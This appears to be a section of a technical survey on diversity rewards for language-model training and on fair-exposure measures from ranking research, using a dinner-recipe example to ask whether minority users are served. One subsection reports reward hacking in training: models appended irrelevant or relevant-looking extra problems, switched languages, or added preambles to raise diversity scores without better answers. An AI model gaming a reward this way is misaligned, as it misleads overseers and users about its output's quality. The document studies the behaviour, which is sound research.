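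The reward also has a quality gate. Write $q_i$ for a bounded quality score, $s_{ij}$ for the similarity between answers $i$ and $j$, and $g_i$ for the gate, which is 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails. Then

$$r_i=\lambda_q\,q_i+\lambda_d\,g_i\,\min_{j\neq i}\frac{1-s_{ij}}{2}-\text{penalties}.$$

To set the gate, the researchers sample five answers to each prompt from the model as it was before training and score them with a reward model. An answer passes if its own score reaches

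$$\tau=s_{\min}+c\,(s_{\max}-\bar{s}),$$

where $s_{\min}$, $s_{\max}$ and $\bar{s}$ are the lowest, highest and average of those five scores and $c$ sets how strict the gate is. The paper gives diversity a weight of 100 and quality a weight of 1, so passing the gate matters a great deal.

The following figures are for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, answering without written reasoning. When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the trained model named 40 different ones, 122% more than the original model. On held-out prompts from the dataset of Jiang and colleagues, the average distance between answers (one minus similarity) rose from 0.132 to 0.482. Average accuracy on seven general benchmarks rose from 62.9% to 73.2%.

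With written reasoning, the distance reached 0.909, which means that answers to the same prompt had an average similarity of about 0.09. That is as low as one would expect for answers to unrelated prompts, although the comparison is rough because embedding models differ. General accuracy held up, at 76.8% compared with 75.8%. But the usefulness score on NoveltyBench's creative prompts fell from 4.90 to 3.39, which suggests that some of the extra distance was not useful to anyone.

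The size of the improvement also depends on the measure. In *Forty Shades of Blue*, average embedding distance rose by 265%, while the score from a classifier trained to recognize conceptually different answers rose by 18%, from 0.400 to 0.472. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but the embedding figure is closest to what training optimized, and it is the one in the abstract.

In the sample answers to a request for one cocktail made with rum, the original model alternated between the piña colada and the margarita, which is made with tequila. One of MODA's roles gave a mojito, and the others invented drinks, including a "Midnight Mallard" with an optional glowing neon feather as garnish.

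### How models earned the reward without better answers

When a reward counts difference, a model can often raise it most easily by adding something irrelevant. Chen and colleagues first trained a model with DQO on GSM8K, using a program that checked only the final answer. The model learned to solve the problem correctly and then keep writing. After working out that Gretchen had 110 coins, it added an unrelated multiple-choice question about powers of five. The checker still marked the answer correct, and the extra text moved the responses' embeddings further apart.

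Chen and colleagues tried to prevent this by multiplying the diversity score by the similarity between the prompt and the response, so that irrelevant text would score lower. The model then added text that looked relevant. In response to a problem about Bobby's lunch breaks, it gave the right answer and then added a new problem about how long Bobby walks his dog. Scoring the whole response with a reward model worked, so DQO uses one even for mathematics. Chen and colleagues list the need for a reward model as a limitation, since many reasoning tasks provide only a check of the final answer.

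Li and colleagues had a similar problem when they replaced Darling's classifier with a count of four-word sequences that no other response contained. On competition mathematics problems, the model switched languages or added reflections on the problem after its answer. In one response, it added a section on what it had learned and predicted its own score. Average single-attempt accuracy was 22.5%, compared with 23.4% for training without a diversity reward and 26.9% for Darling.

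*Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides a clearer test, also in mathematics. It compares four ways of applying the same diversity bonus, which measured differences in wording or in the equations used. Rewarding diversity in all responses, or only in wrong ones, made responses far longer and sharply reduced accuracy. A length penalty controlled length but did not restore accuracy. Accuracy held up only when the bonus was limited to correct responses.

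Hu and colleagues also present a theorem that their bonus leaves the best policy unchanged, but it can't hold as stated. By their own derivation, the bonus over a whole response sums to that response's diversity score, up to a discount factor, so it can change which of two responses earns more. Such theorems usually require the added quantity to be zero, or at least the same for every response, once the response is finished. Their experiment is consistent with this, since a harmless bonus would not have ruined the accuracy.

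MODA's penalties are a list of similar tricks that its developers had to block:

- The length penalty applies to long answers, which have more room for material that other answers lack. It addresses a fault in the quality score too, because the reward model favours wordy answers. One model, GLM-4-9B, still learned to open with needless preambles such as "As a model...". Removing them from its answers raised their usefulness score by 20%.
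- The language penalty applies when the answer's language doesn't match the prompt's. A translated recipe can land far from the original in embedding space even though it makes the same dinner. GLM-4-9B mixed languages so badly that the researchers raised this penalty at least a hundredfold.
- The format penalty covers unusual formatting and answers that mention their own role. A label such as "Role 3" distinguishes one answer from the others and tells the user nothing.

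The quality gate helps more than any of these. When *Forty Shades of Blue* trained the same model on diversity alone, the distance between answers reached 0.993, nearly the value for completely unrelated texts, and accuracy under the numbered roles fell to 10.7%. Summing the quality and diversity rewards with a diversity weight of 10 gave 5.7% accuracy. A weight of 1 kept accuracy at 68.0% but added little variety. With the gate, a training run of the same length gave 71.6% accuracy and somewhat more variety than the weight of 1.

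These tricks are easy to recognize, because no reader wants an extra problem about a dog. A stew recipe given to a vegan is harder to catch, since it passes all these checks by being relevant, well written and different from the chicken recipe.

### Small differences that decide the matter

Embedding distance can rank pairs of dinner recipes in nearly the opposite order from the one a vegan would give. The table applies the formulas to pairs of recipes, using illustrative similarities rather than measured ones. The DQO column gives the extra reward for the second recipe compared with an exact repeat of the first. For two responses with similarity $s$ and a diversity weight of 1, this is $\log\big((4-s^2)/3\big)$.

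| Pair of recipes | Similarity $s$ | Determinant $1-s^2$ | Extra credit in DQO | Distance in MODA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two meat dishes in very different styles | 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Two meat dishes in more similar styles | 0.7 | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| A meat dish and its vegan version | 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| A lentil curry with ghee and the same curry with oil | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

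Only the last two pairs include a dish that a vegan can eat. Yet the pair of very different meat dishes scores five times as high on the determinant as the meat dish paired with its vegan version. In MODA, the vegan version also lowers the meat dish's reward, because each is now the other's nearest alternative. Training therefore discourages the close adaptations that many people with dietary restrictions ask for.

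A similarity of 0.2 is probably too low for two dinner recipes. The second row is the fairer comparison, because its similarity is close to the median that Schaeffer and colleagues found for plainly different ideas. The vegan version still gets a much smaller reward there, but the ratio on the determinant falls from five to less than three. The 0.9 is a guess, and a vegan version with new ingredients throughout might have a lower similarity.

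The available evidence, such as Qiu and colleagues' finding that embeddings only loosely match people's judgements, is more about embeddings in general than about small, decisive changes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that DQO depends on the quality of its embeddings and that different tasks may need different kinds of diversity. They got similar results with several embedding models, but they measured those results by quality scores and shared wording, which would not have revealed a weakness common to all the embeddings.

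A classifier like Darling's could do better here. The vegan version would get as much credit as any other new dish, however few words had changed, if the classifier labels it a different answer, and no credit for differing from the original otherwise. We can't tell which is more likely from the 78% accuracy of Darling's classifier on general chat responses, and the people who labelled its training pairs may have considered two versions of a curry the same answer.

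Even a perfect measure of meaning would not capture which person wants which answer. Suppose a vegan and a meat-eater send the same prompt, and the model happens to give the curry to the vegan and the chicken to the meat-eater. If the answers were swapped, both people would be worse off, but the two texts would be the same, so the determinant, the classifier's groups and the distance to the nearest alternative would not change. The quality scores would not change either, because they also ignore who is asking.

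The same holds if the people exchange preferences instead of answers. The population as a whole still likes each dish as much as before, so a reward model fitted to its choices would be the same. Group-conditional utility (the value each group gets by its own standards) can change completely while every term in these objectives stays fixed. Reweighting the terms cannot correct this, because none of them contains information about groups.

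If the prompt says "vegan", the reward model can at least penalize meat. The diversity term still favours answers that differ widely, so the quality term has to keep them vegan.

### Whose idea of quality

Every method here relies on a quality score to filter out useless variety, and for open-ended prompts that score comes from one reward model for everybody. An unpopular answer may therefore score too low to pass, as with the threshold of GX-Chen and colleagues. This is an inference from the formulas, since *Forty Shades of Blue* doesn't report how often answers preferred by different groups pass its gate.

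Suppose the reward model fits the dinner example exactly, with 95 people in 100 preferring the chicken to the curry. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chicken scores $\log 19\approx 2.94$ points higher than the curry. Set the curry's score to 0, and suppose four of the original model's five answers are chicken and one is curry. The highest score is 2.94 and the average is 2.36, so the gate is $0+0.59c$, and the curry falls below it for any positive $c$. In general, the lowest-scoring of the five answers always fails the gate unless all five score the same. A model that already suggested a vegan dinner one time in five would therefore get no diversity reward for continuing to do so.

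The result changes if a garbled recipe scoring −3 replaces the curry among the five answers. The gate then drops to $-3+1.19c$, and a curry written during training passes as long as $c$ is below about 2.5. So whether a minority's answer counts as good enough can depend on how bad the worst of five samples happened to be.

The size of the majority also matters. If only 60 people in 100 preferred the chicken, the gap would be 0.41 points, and ordinary differences in how well the recipes are written could easily outweigh it. Real raters may also judge a recipe by its clarity as much as by whether they would eat it, so a good vegan recipe might score well with meat-eaters. The objection is therefore strongest for answers that the majority dislikes, such as an unpopular political or religious view. For answers that most people merely wouldn't choose, a gate may work better than the standard objective,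 because the diversity reward for an answer that passes no longer depends on its popularity.

Darling multiplies quality by distinctness instead of using a threshold, but the effect is similar. For example, a group of eight responses might contain six versions of the roast chicken with quality scores of 0.95, one beef stew with a score of 0.90, and one lentil curry with a score of 0.05. Each chicken recipe differs from two of the seven other responses, so its reward is $0.95\times 2/7\approx 0.27$. The stew and the curry each differ from all seven, so their rewards are their full quality scores. GRPO reinforces responses whose rewards are above the group's average, which is 0.32 here, so the stew becomes more likely and the curry less likely, even though they are equally distinct. The curry would need a quality score above about 0.36 for training to make it more likely.

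Bradley-Terry scores cause a further problem because only the differences between them matter. Adding a constant to every score doesn't affect standard training, but it does affect rewards that multiply the score by a diversity value. If an unpopular answer scores −2, a larger diversity value lowers its reward, which penalizes the answer for being distinctive. Developers can avoid this by first adding a constant that makes every score positive, but the size of that constant then affects how much diversity counts.

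The gate probably also makes more errors on answers that divide people, where Jiang and colleagues found reward models less reliable.

### What the methods were built for

Much of this criticism arguably judges these methods by a goal their developers never had. The developers wanted better stories, more scientific hypotheses and a higher chance that one of many attempts at a hard problem succeeds, and by those standards the methods work. Compared with GRPO, Darling raised the share of competition problems solved within 128 attempts by 7.6 percentage points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 10.2 for a 14-billion-parameter one. It also improved results on single attempts. Hu and colleagues' method solved half of the problems from a 2025 mathematics competition within 32 attempts, 6.7 percentage points more than a competing method that tries to preserve entropy. On a test of proposing hypotheses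 from data, MODA raised the distance between answers from 0.144 to 0.547, while average quality fell from 4.03 to 3.80 out of 5.

The papers mention users' differing tastes in passing. Chen and colleagues say that a loss of diversity limits personalization, and *Forty Shades of Blue* lists "pluralistic perspectives" among the uses that suffer. But neither paper tests whether people with different preferences are better served, or presents its method as a way to help minorities, so their diversity scores are not evidence that minorities are better served.

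The gains could extend to a vegan who collects many answers and picks one by their own standards, as a checker does in mathematics. If training raised the chance of a vegan recipe from 1% to 5%, the chance of at least one in ten independent answers would rise from about 10% to 40%. But someone has to request all ten answers, and MODA produces varied answers when the software runs the prompt under several roles. A person who asks for a dinner recipe gets one answer from the standard mode.

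## Fair exposure, in one ranking and averaged over many

Readers of a ranked list look mostly at the top, a habit called position bias, so a tiny difference in how well two items match a search can become a large difference in how many people see them.

### Six job applicants

In *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, Singh and Joachims (2018) imagine a site that shows employers six applicants for a software engineering job, three men and three women. Each applicant has a relevance score. A score of 0.77 means 77% of employers who run this search would find the applicant relevant. The usual rule sorts applicants by relevance, which puts all three men above all three women.

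A common approximation gives the item at rank $j$ an exposure of $1/\log_2(1+j)$:

| Rank | Applicant | Relevance | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man | 0.80 | 1.000 |
| 2 | Man | 0.79 | 0.631 |
| 3 | Man | 0.78 | 0.500 |
| 4 | Woman | 0.77 | 0.431 |
| 5 | Woman | 0.76 | 0.387 |
| 6 | Woman | 0.75 | 0.356 |

The men get a total exposure of 2.13 and the women 1.17. The women's average relevance is only 0.03 lower, but they get 45% less exposure. The paper gives the difference as 30%, which seems to be a slip. A different logarithm base would not explain it, because the base cancels in the ratio of the two totals. The paper also reports that the men get about 1.75 times as much exposure per unit of relevance, which fits a 45% difference, whereas a 30% difference would give about 1.4.

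A site doesn't have to show everyone the same list. If it varies the order, an item's exposure is an average over the ranks where it might appear:

$$\text{Exposure}(i)=\sum_j P_{ij}\,v_j$$

Here $P_{ij}$ is the probability that item $i$ appears at rank $j$, and $v_j$ is the attention that rank $j$ gets. One of the fairness rules that Singh and Joachims propose makes exposure proportional to merit, which they measure by relevance. For two groups $A$ and $B$, using group averages, the rule is

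$$\frac{\text{Exposure}(A)}{\text{Merit}(A)}=\frac{\text{Exposure}(B)}{\text{Merit}(B)}.$$

For the six applicants, this gives the men an exposure of 1.68 and the women 1.62, a difference of about 4%. The site could achieve this by listing the men first in 53% of searches and the women first in 47%. Singh and Joachims instead compute the mixture of rankings that serves employers best while satisfying the rule. In this example, even giving both groups exactly equal exposure lowers the standard quality score by only 0.4%, and the proportional rule lowers it by less.

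Equal exposure ignores merit. If the women's relevance scores were 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, it would produce the same mixture of rankings as before, and about half the applicants near the top would be people almost no employer wanted. The proportional rule avoids this, but its result depends on how merit is measured. Singh and Joachims average relevance over everyone who runs the search, so merit is close to popularity. They point out that the women's slightly lower scores could come from 3% of employers being biased against women, but they do not address that problem.

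### Claims of the searcher and claims of the searched

Diversity and fairness can both bring a wider range of items to the top of a list, but Singh and Joachims argue that they have different purposes. A search engine diversifies its results to help the searcher. Somebody who types "jaguar" may mean the animal or the car, so a list with both is more likely to include what they want, while a second copy of the same page adds little. Fairness concerns what is owed to those being ranked. A job applicant ranked fourth has a claim to some attention even if the employer would be just as satisfied without seeing her.

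Porcaro, Castillo and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness and Diversity in Information Access Systems*, also warn that diversity does not imply fairness, although more diversity can lead to fair outcomes. They trace part of the difference to the measures' origins, since researchers developed fairness measures in response to social problems, whereas many diversity measures came from other fields. Simpson's index, for instance, comes from ecology, and Shannon's index is the entropy that an entropy bonus rewards. Fairness and diversity overlap when somebody names the groups that matter and asks for an even spread across them.

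The vegans in the dinner example are searchers, so a list of ten recipes with one vegan dish would serve them as the mixed list serves people who search for "jaguar". A chatbot that gives one recipe can't cover several tastes at once. If it knows nothing about the user, the most useful single answer is always the chicken. The case for ever giving the curry has to rest on something more like fairness, the idea that the curry, or the people who want it, should get a share of the answers over time.

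### Taking turns

Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *Equity of Attention*, developed this idea of a share over time. They start from the observation that a single ranking can hardly ever be fair to each item. Two equally relevant flats on a rental site can't both be at the top. They therefore require fairness of the running totals, which they call amortised fairness. A sequence of $m$ rankings is fair if, for every pair of items $i$ and $k$,

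$$\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{m}a_i^l}{\sum_{l=1}^{m}r_i^l}=\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{m}a_k^l}{\sum_{l=1}^{m}r_k^l},$$

where $a_i^l$ is the attention that item $i$ gets in ranking $l$ and $r_i^l$ is its relevance there. Attention and relevance each add up to 1 within a ranking.

One of the attention models in the paper gives all the attention to the top item, as on services such as Uber that show only the best match, so any single ranking of the two flats leaves one with none. If the site swaps the flats each time, each has had one unit of attention after two rankings, which is what its relevance entitles it to. If the site never swaps them, the second flat is 50 units short after 100 rankings.

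The same approach works for unequal items. Before each new ranking, the method of Biega and colleagues picks the order that brings total attention closest to total relevance, within a limit on how far the quality of the ranking may fall. Here is the result without that limit for flat A with a relevance of 0.6 and flat B with 0.4:

| Ranking | On top | Total attention (A, B) | Total relevance (A, B) | Sum of the gaps |
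|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1, 0 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 2 | B | 1, 1 | 1.2, 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 3 | A | 2, 1 | 1.8, 1.2 | 0.4 |
| 4 | B | 2, 2 | 2.4, 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 5 | A | 3, 2 | 3.0, 2.0 | 0 |

The five rankings are fair only when taken together. Reaching that balance takes more rankings when there are more items. When Biega and colleagues applied the method to 3,944 Airbnb listings in Boston, with all attention going to the top-ranked listing, the gaps came close to zero only about once every 3,944 rankings.

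### From flats to viewpoints

In *Assessing Viewpoint Diversity in Search Results Using Ranking Fairness Metrics*, Draws, Tintarev and Gadiraju (2020) apply fair-ranking measures to opinions. Their example is a search for "Should Zoos Exist?" whose results mostly favour zoos. They treat documents that oppose zoos as the protected group, a role usually reserved for groups defined by gender or race, and measure whether those documents are as common near the top as in the whole list. The standard is the view's share of the documents, so if 5% of them oppose zoos, a ranking passes when about 5% of the top results do, even if half the readers want zoos closed.

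For a language model, the items become viewpoints, and a viewpoint's exposure becomes the probability that the model expresses it. If $\sigma(y)$ is the viewpoint of response $y$, the exposure of viewpoint $s$ on prompt $x$ is

$$p_\pi(s\mid x)=\sum_{y:\,\sigma(y)=s}\pi(y\mid x).$$

*Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure* (Diaz, Mitra and colleagues, 2020) is the closest parallel in ranking research. It studies systems that draw a new ranking each time somebody runs the same query, much as a language model draws a new answer each time. Its principle is that equally relevant items should get equal exposure on average. Standard preference training can depart from this principle more sharply than the job site does, since it can turn a 51/49 split among raters into a 98/2 split in the output.

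The analogy has limits because a viewpoint, like a recipe, gains nothing from being seen. Its fair share of exposure matters only if it benefits people, either the readers or those who hold the view and want others to hear it. Singh and Joachims give an example of the second kind, in which fair ranking gives speakers access to willing listeners. A small religious community might care a lot about how a chatbot describes its beliefs to outsiders, even if none of its members ever use the chatbot. The vegans, by contrast, benefit from a curry recipe only if they receive it.

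Merit is a further difficulty, because in preference training it comes from a reward model fitted to everybody. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) provide some evidence of the effect in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*. They used questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. They trained reward models on data that favoured one side on 75% of the questions and the other side on a random 25%. On new questions, the reward models scored the majority's side higher 90% to 100% of the time, depending on the value. They even did so on most of the training questions where the data favoured the minority's side.

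The scores did not reflect the size of the majority either. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 75/25 split corresponds to a score gap of $\log 3$, or about 1.1. The median gaps were between 0.03 and 0.26, which would imply majorities of only 51% to 56%. Even so, with very little KL penalty, a language model trained on these scores chose the majority's side on 93% of questions, about the same as one trained on unanimous data.

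Random disagreement is a crude proxy for a minority, though. Real minorities disagree consistently about particular things, and a reward model might learn that pattern if the prompts revealed it. The experiment shows more clearly that a reward model can treat scattered dissent as noise than that it would do the same to a real minority's preferences.

Biega and colleagues suggest equal attention when the relevance scores look biased and nobody can confidently correct them. With opinions, the result depends on how somebody divides them. If "lower taxes" is split into two views, one about businesses and one about households, it gets twice as much attention as a view left whole.

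### Setting the mix directly

Dierking and colleagues avoid having to measure merit: the developer specifies a target distribution over perspectives, $q$, and training penalises the model for departing from it. Their method, stance-distribution matching, is in effect amortised fairness for language models, with $q$ in place of relevance.

In the notation of the standard objective, with $\kappa$ as the weight on the new penalty, the method maximises

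$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\kappa D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\pi\,\|\,q).$$

The last term depends only on how often each perspective appears. Dierking and colleagues prove that the best policy therefore keeps the ordinary policy's distribution of responses within each perspective and changes only how common the perspectives are. The new mix is

$$p^*(s)\propto p_0(s)^{1-w}\,q(s)^{w},\qquad w=\frac{\kappa}{\kappa+\beta},$$

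where $p_0$ is the mix under ordinary preference training. This is a geometric interpolation between $p_0$ and $q$, which is different from an average of the two percentages. The table applies it to an 80/20 split among raters, with an even reference policy, $\beta=0.1$ and a target that is also 80/20.

| Stance weight $\kappa$ | $w$ | Odds for the majority's view | Minority's share |
|---|---|---|---|
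| 0 (standard training) | 0 | about 1,000,000 to 1 | 0.0001% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 2,048 to 1 | 0.05% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 14 to 1 | 6.7% |
| 9.9 | 0.99 | 4.5 to 1 | 18% |

At $w=0.5$, an ordinary average would give the minority about 10%, but the geometric average gives it 0.05%. A developer who wants the output to be close to the target must weight the new penalty far more heavily than the old one.

The method has two advantages over an entropy bonus. Because it counts perspectives, the minority's share no longer shrinks when a developer spreads the majority's answer over ten phrasings that each have the original's score and together have its reference probability. The new penalty also keeps the lower-scoring view from vanishing as $\beta$ falls to zero, which happens in standard training. Each view's share instead approaches a value proportional to $q(s)\,e^{M_s/\kappa}$, where $M_s$ is the best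 score available within that view. In the 80/20 example with $\kappa=1$, the odds settle at 16 to 1, which leaves the minority just under 6%. The minority's share can be much smaller, since with $\kappa=0.1$ the odds would be about four million to one.

All of this assumes that someone can tell which perspective a response expresses. In the working version, one language model judges whether a question engages the chosen value at all, and only the questions that do get the penalty. For each of those, the model in training writes eight answers, and the judge places every answer on a seven-point scale between the two poles. The software keeps a running tally of roughly the last 256 ratings and gives each answer an extra reward of

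$$\kappa\big(\log q(s)-\log\hat p(s)\big),$$

where $\hat p(s)$ is the stance's current share of the tally. With $\kappa=1$, a stance that should make up 25% of answers but makes up 5% earns about 1.6 points, and one that makes up 60% loses about 0.9.

The tally pools all relevant questions. Matching the target on each question separately would require many samples per question, and Dierking and colleagues argue that the pooled target is also more natural. A separate target for each question would make the model change its stance when somebody asks the same question twice, but they say the mix of perspectives across questions is what matters in use.

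They report two preliminary runs, both with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Each run rewarded one side of one value and set a target mix for a different value. In the first run, which set a target for attitudes to hierarchy, the divergence between the model's mix and the target fell from 0.58 to 0.24. The model's average probability of choosing the rewarded side rose from 43% to 97%. In the second run, the target was an even split between individualism and collectivism, and the divergence fell from 1.12 to 0.67. Many of the questions in that run also involved the rewarded value, so the two goals partly conflicted.

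So, at least in these two runs, a developer can shift the mix of answers on one question of value while training hard on another. The evidence is still thin. The results compare the trained model with the model before training, not with a run that used the reward without the stance penalty. The same judge supplied the training signal and measured the outcome. Neither target came from a survey of what any population believes, and both gave no weight to neutral answers. Most of the improvement in the second run came from neutral answers falling from 24% to 14%, and a reader who disagrees with the majority may not be better off without them. Dierking and colleagues leave open how to choose targets and whether the method preserves the model's ability to take a requested view.

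The runs also leave out the case that matters most for minorities, in which the reward and the target conflict on the same question.

### What an average can hide

Dierking and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that pooling lets a model meet the target while answering every question one-sidedly, as long as its answers to different questions favour different sides in the right proportions. A model that matches the target on each question also matches it overall, but the reverse does not hold.

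Suppose the target is for a model to express the minority's view on 20% of 100 prompts. Eighty of the prompts are trivial, such as requests for a party theme or a dog's name, and 20 are consequential, such as questions about medical decisions or how to raise a child. A model that expresses the minority's view on 20 of the trivial prompts and none of the consequential ones meets the target exactly.

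Training could produce this result without anyone intending it. If the pooled mix must equal the target, the policy that loses the least on the original objective multiplies the minority view's odds by the same factor on every prompt, though the paper doesn't derive this. Most of the increase in that view's probability then goes to prompts where it was already fairly likely.

For example, suppose raters split 55/45 on the 80 trivial prompts and 80/20 on the 20 consequential ones, again with an even reference policy and $\beta=0.1$. Under ordinary training, the minority's view appears in about 12% of answers to the trivial prompts and one in a million answers to the consequential ones. Multiplying its odds by about 2.5 raises the pooled share to the 20% target. The view then appears in 25% of answers to trivial prompts and about two in a million answers to consequential ones.

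The splits are invented, and the effect would reverse if opinion were more evenly divided on the consequential questions. The method doesn't favour either outcome, because the extra reward for a stance is the same whatever the question. Training also uses only the differences among the eight answers to a question, so if all eight take the same stance, the extra reward can't favour one over another. The model's answers are therefore hardest to change on the questions where it is most one-sided.

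Balagopalan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What's in a Query*, found the same weakness in amortised ranking, where earlier measures treat all attention as good. They give the example of a female doctor who gets her fair share of attention over a series of searches, but only from those such as "rude" and "bad dentist". They call this fairwashing because the rankings look fairer than they are.

Their remedy multiplies attention and relevance by the query's polarity, a number that is positive for favourable searches and negative for unfavourable ones. For example, two equally relevant doctors might appear in two favourable and two unfavourable searches, with all attention going to the top result. If one doctor comes first in both favourable searches and the other in both unfavourable ones, their attention totals are two each and look fair. With polarities of +1 and −1, the totals become +2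 and −2, while equal treatment would give both doctors zero. On their four datasets, two of them synthetic, every fairness measure they tested changed when they included polarity. Rankings often looked fairer without it, especially in comparisons between groups.

Balagopalan and colleagues also object to comparing averages alone, and propose comparing whole distributions of attention and relevance. This would catch part of the problem with the 100 prompts. A model that gives the minority's view a 20% chance on every prompt and one that gives it 25% on the 80 trivial prompts and nothing on the other 20 have the same average but different distributions. But one of their measures sorts the attention values before comparing them, so it would give the same score if the 20 neglected prompts were trivial ones.

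To tell these cases apart, someone has to weight the prompts by importance, which the framework allows because it accepts query properties other than polarity. If each consequential prompt counts ten times as much as a trivial one, the minority's share in the example drops from 20% to 7%. But people disagree about what is consequential. Whether a soup contains meat stock is a detail to most people but decisive for a vegan, so weights based on what most people find important could reintroduce the majority's bias.

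Diaz and colleagues instead require fairness separately for each query, partly because a system that balances exposure across queries can give an item more exposure on queries where it is inappropriate. For a language model, this requirement would rule out leaving the minority's view out of answers to medical questions and making up for it with suggestions for party themes. It would also bring back the inconsistency that Dierking and colleagues wanted to avoid, since a person who asked the same medical question five times would get the minority's view about once.

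### When fair exposure leaves an item worse off

Exposure measures how often an item appears, not what results from it. Saito and Joachims (2022), in *Fair Ranking as Fair Division*, note that a job site could give men and women equal exposure by showing the men for high-paying jobs and the women for low-paying ones. They also question the proportional rule, since nobody has explained why exposure should be proportional to relevance rather than, say, to its square.

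Their counterexample has two users and two items, and each user sees only the top item. Item A has a relevance of 0.8 to the first user and 0.5 to the second, for a total merit of 1.3. Item B has a relevance of 0.3 to the first user and 0.4 to the second, for a total merit of 0.7. An item's impact is its exposure to each user multiplied by its relevance to that user, summed over both users.

| Policy | First user sees | Second user sees | Impact of A | Impact of B | Total |
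|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant item | A | A | 1.30 | 0 | 1.30 |
| Exposure proportional to merit | A | A 30%, B 70% | 0.95 | 0.28 | 1.23 |
| Random order | A or B equally | A or B equally | 0.65 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Largest product of impacts | A | B | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.20 |

Item B has a smaller impact under the proportional rule than if the site had tossed a coin for each user. Its impact would rise to 0.42 if it had item A's positions. Economists call this envy, and an allocation is envy-free if no participant would gain by swapping. Saito and Joachims prove that both problems can grow with the size of the market. In their worst cases with $n$ users and $n$ items, the gain from swapping grows in proportion to $n$, and the item's impact relative to random order shrinks in proportion to $1/n$.

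Saito and Joachims propose choosing the rankings that maximise the product of the items' impacts, known as Nash social welfare. The product is zero if any item has zero impact, so no item can end up with nothing. In the example, this policy shows each user a different item. Both items do better than under random order, neither would gain from a swap, and the users' total falls only from 1.30 to 1.20. They show that when people see only the top item, no item under this policy ever does worse than under random order or would gain from a swap.

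The method relies on telling users apart. A chatbot that gets the same dinner request from 95 meat-eaters and five vegans can't do this, so it has to draw every answer from the same distribution. If a dish's impact is the number of people who receive it and prefer it, and $x$ is the share of answers that suggest the curry, then the impacts are $5x$ for the curry and $95(1-x)$ for the chicken. Their product is largest at $x=0.5$, where half of all the answers would be curry and, on average, only 50 of the 100 people would get the dinner they prefer.

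Saito and Joachims also describe a version that gives more weight to items with more merit. Its simplest form cuts the curry's share to 5%, the same as under exposure proportional to merit. On average, 90.5 people then get the dinner they prefer, including 0.25 vegans, compared with 95 people if the model always suggests chicken. If the model could tell who was asking, it could give all 100 people the dinner they prefer by suggesting chicken to 95 and curry to five, which would leave each dish's exposure unchanged.

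## Measuring how well each group of users is served

To tell whether outputs reach the users who want them, we have to measure what each group receives and how much they value it.

### Group-conditional utility

Group-conditional utility is the average value that members of a group get from a model on their own prompts, by their own preferences. For a group $g$,

$$U_g(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_g,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[u_g(x,y)\big],$$

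where $\mathcal{D}_g$ is the mix of prompts that the group sends and $u_g(x,y)$ is the value its members place on response $y$. The standard training objective has everybody's prompts in place of $\mathcal{D}_g$ and one reward model's score in place of $u_g$. Both changes matter. If vegans ask about cooking more often than other people do, a model that is bad at vegan cooking looks better on the average prompt than it does to vegans. A group's own prompts also contain whatever its members say about themselves, which the model can use.

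Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Interpolating Item and User Fairness in Multi-Sided Recommendations*, define almost the same quantity for sites that recommend one item at a time. They sort users into types and measure each type's outcome as the value of each item to that type, weighted by the probability that the site shows it to them. The best policy for users shows each type its favourite item. In the paper's worst case with $N$ items, a policy designed to be fair to the items leaves every user with at most $2/N$ of the value they could have had, or 0.2% with a thousand items. The paper therefore proposes guaranteeing each type a fixed fraction of its own best outcome, which also avoids comparing one group's ratings with another's.

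### Four policies for two groups

Suppose group A makes up 80% of users and group B 20%, and a prompt has five possible answers. Four of them, such as four meat dishes, are worth 1 to A and nothing to B. The fifth is worth 1 to B and nothing to A. The table compares four policies and gives their entropy in bits, where an even choice between two answers has one bit.

| Policy | Entropy of all output | A's utility | B's utility | Average over all users |
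|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same A answer | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Even spread over the four A answers | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| One A answer 80% of the time, the B answer 20%, at random | 0.72 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.68 |
| Each group gets an answer of its own | 0.72 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

The most diverse of these policies gives B nothing. An even spread over all five answers would be more diverse, at 2.32 bits, and would give A 0.8 and B 0.2. The random 80/20 mix gives each group the same amount as the even spread, with less than a third of the entropy.

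The last two policies produce the same overall output, 80% A answers and 20% B answers. So no measure of output diversity can distinguish a policy that gives B 0.2 from one that gives B everything it wants.

Measuring variety separately for each user makes things worse. Anyone who sent a B user's prompt 50 times under the last policy would get the same answer every time, and might conclude that the model is badly narrow. One could instead measure how much the answer depends on the user's group, using the mutual information

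$$I(G;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid G),$$

where $H(Y)$ is the entropy of all the output and $H(Y\mid G)$ is the average entropy within a group. This is 0 for the random mix and 0.72 bits for the last policy. But it is also 0.72 bits for a policy that gives each group the other group's answer, which is worth nothing to anybody. A useful measure needs to include what people want as well as what they receive.

The random mix also lowers the average from 0.80 to 0.68, because each B user gains 0.2, each A user loses 0.2, and there are four times as many A users. Someone who cares most about the worst-off group may still prefer the mix. Max-min training, which maximises that group's utility, would go further, to a 50/50 mix, if the model could not tell the groups apart.

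### When random variety is enough

Random variety helps B users much more when people can see several answers and choose. If each of $n$ independent answers suits a B user with probability $p$, the chance that at least one does is $1-(1-p)^n$. With five answers from the 80/20 mix, a B user finds a suitable one 67% of the time, and an A user nearly always finds one. A B user never finds one if the five answers come from the even spread over A answers.

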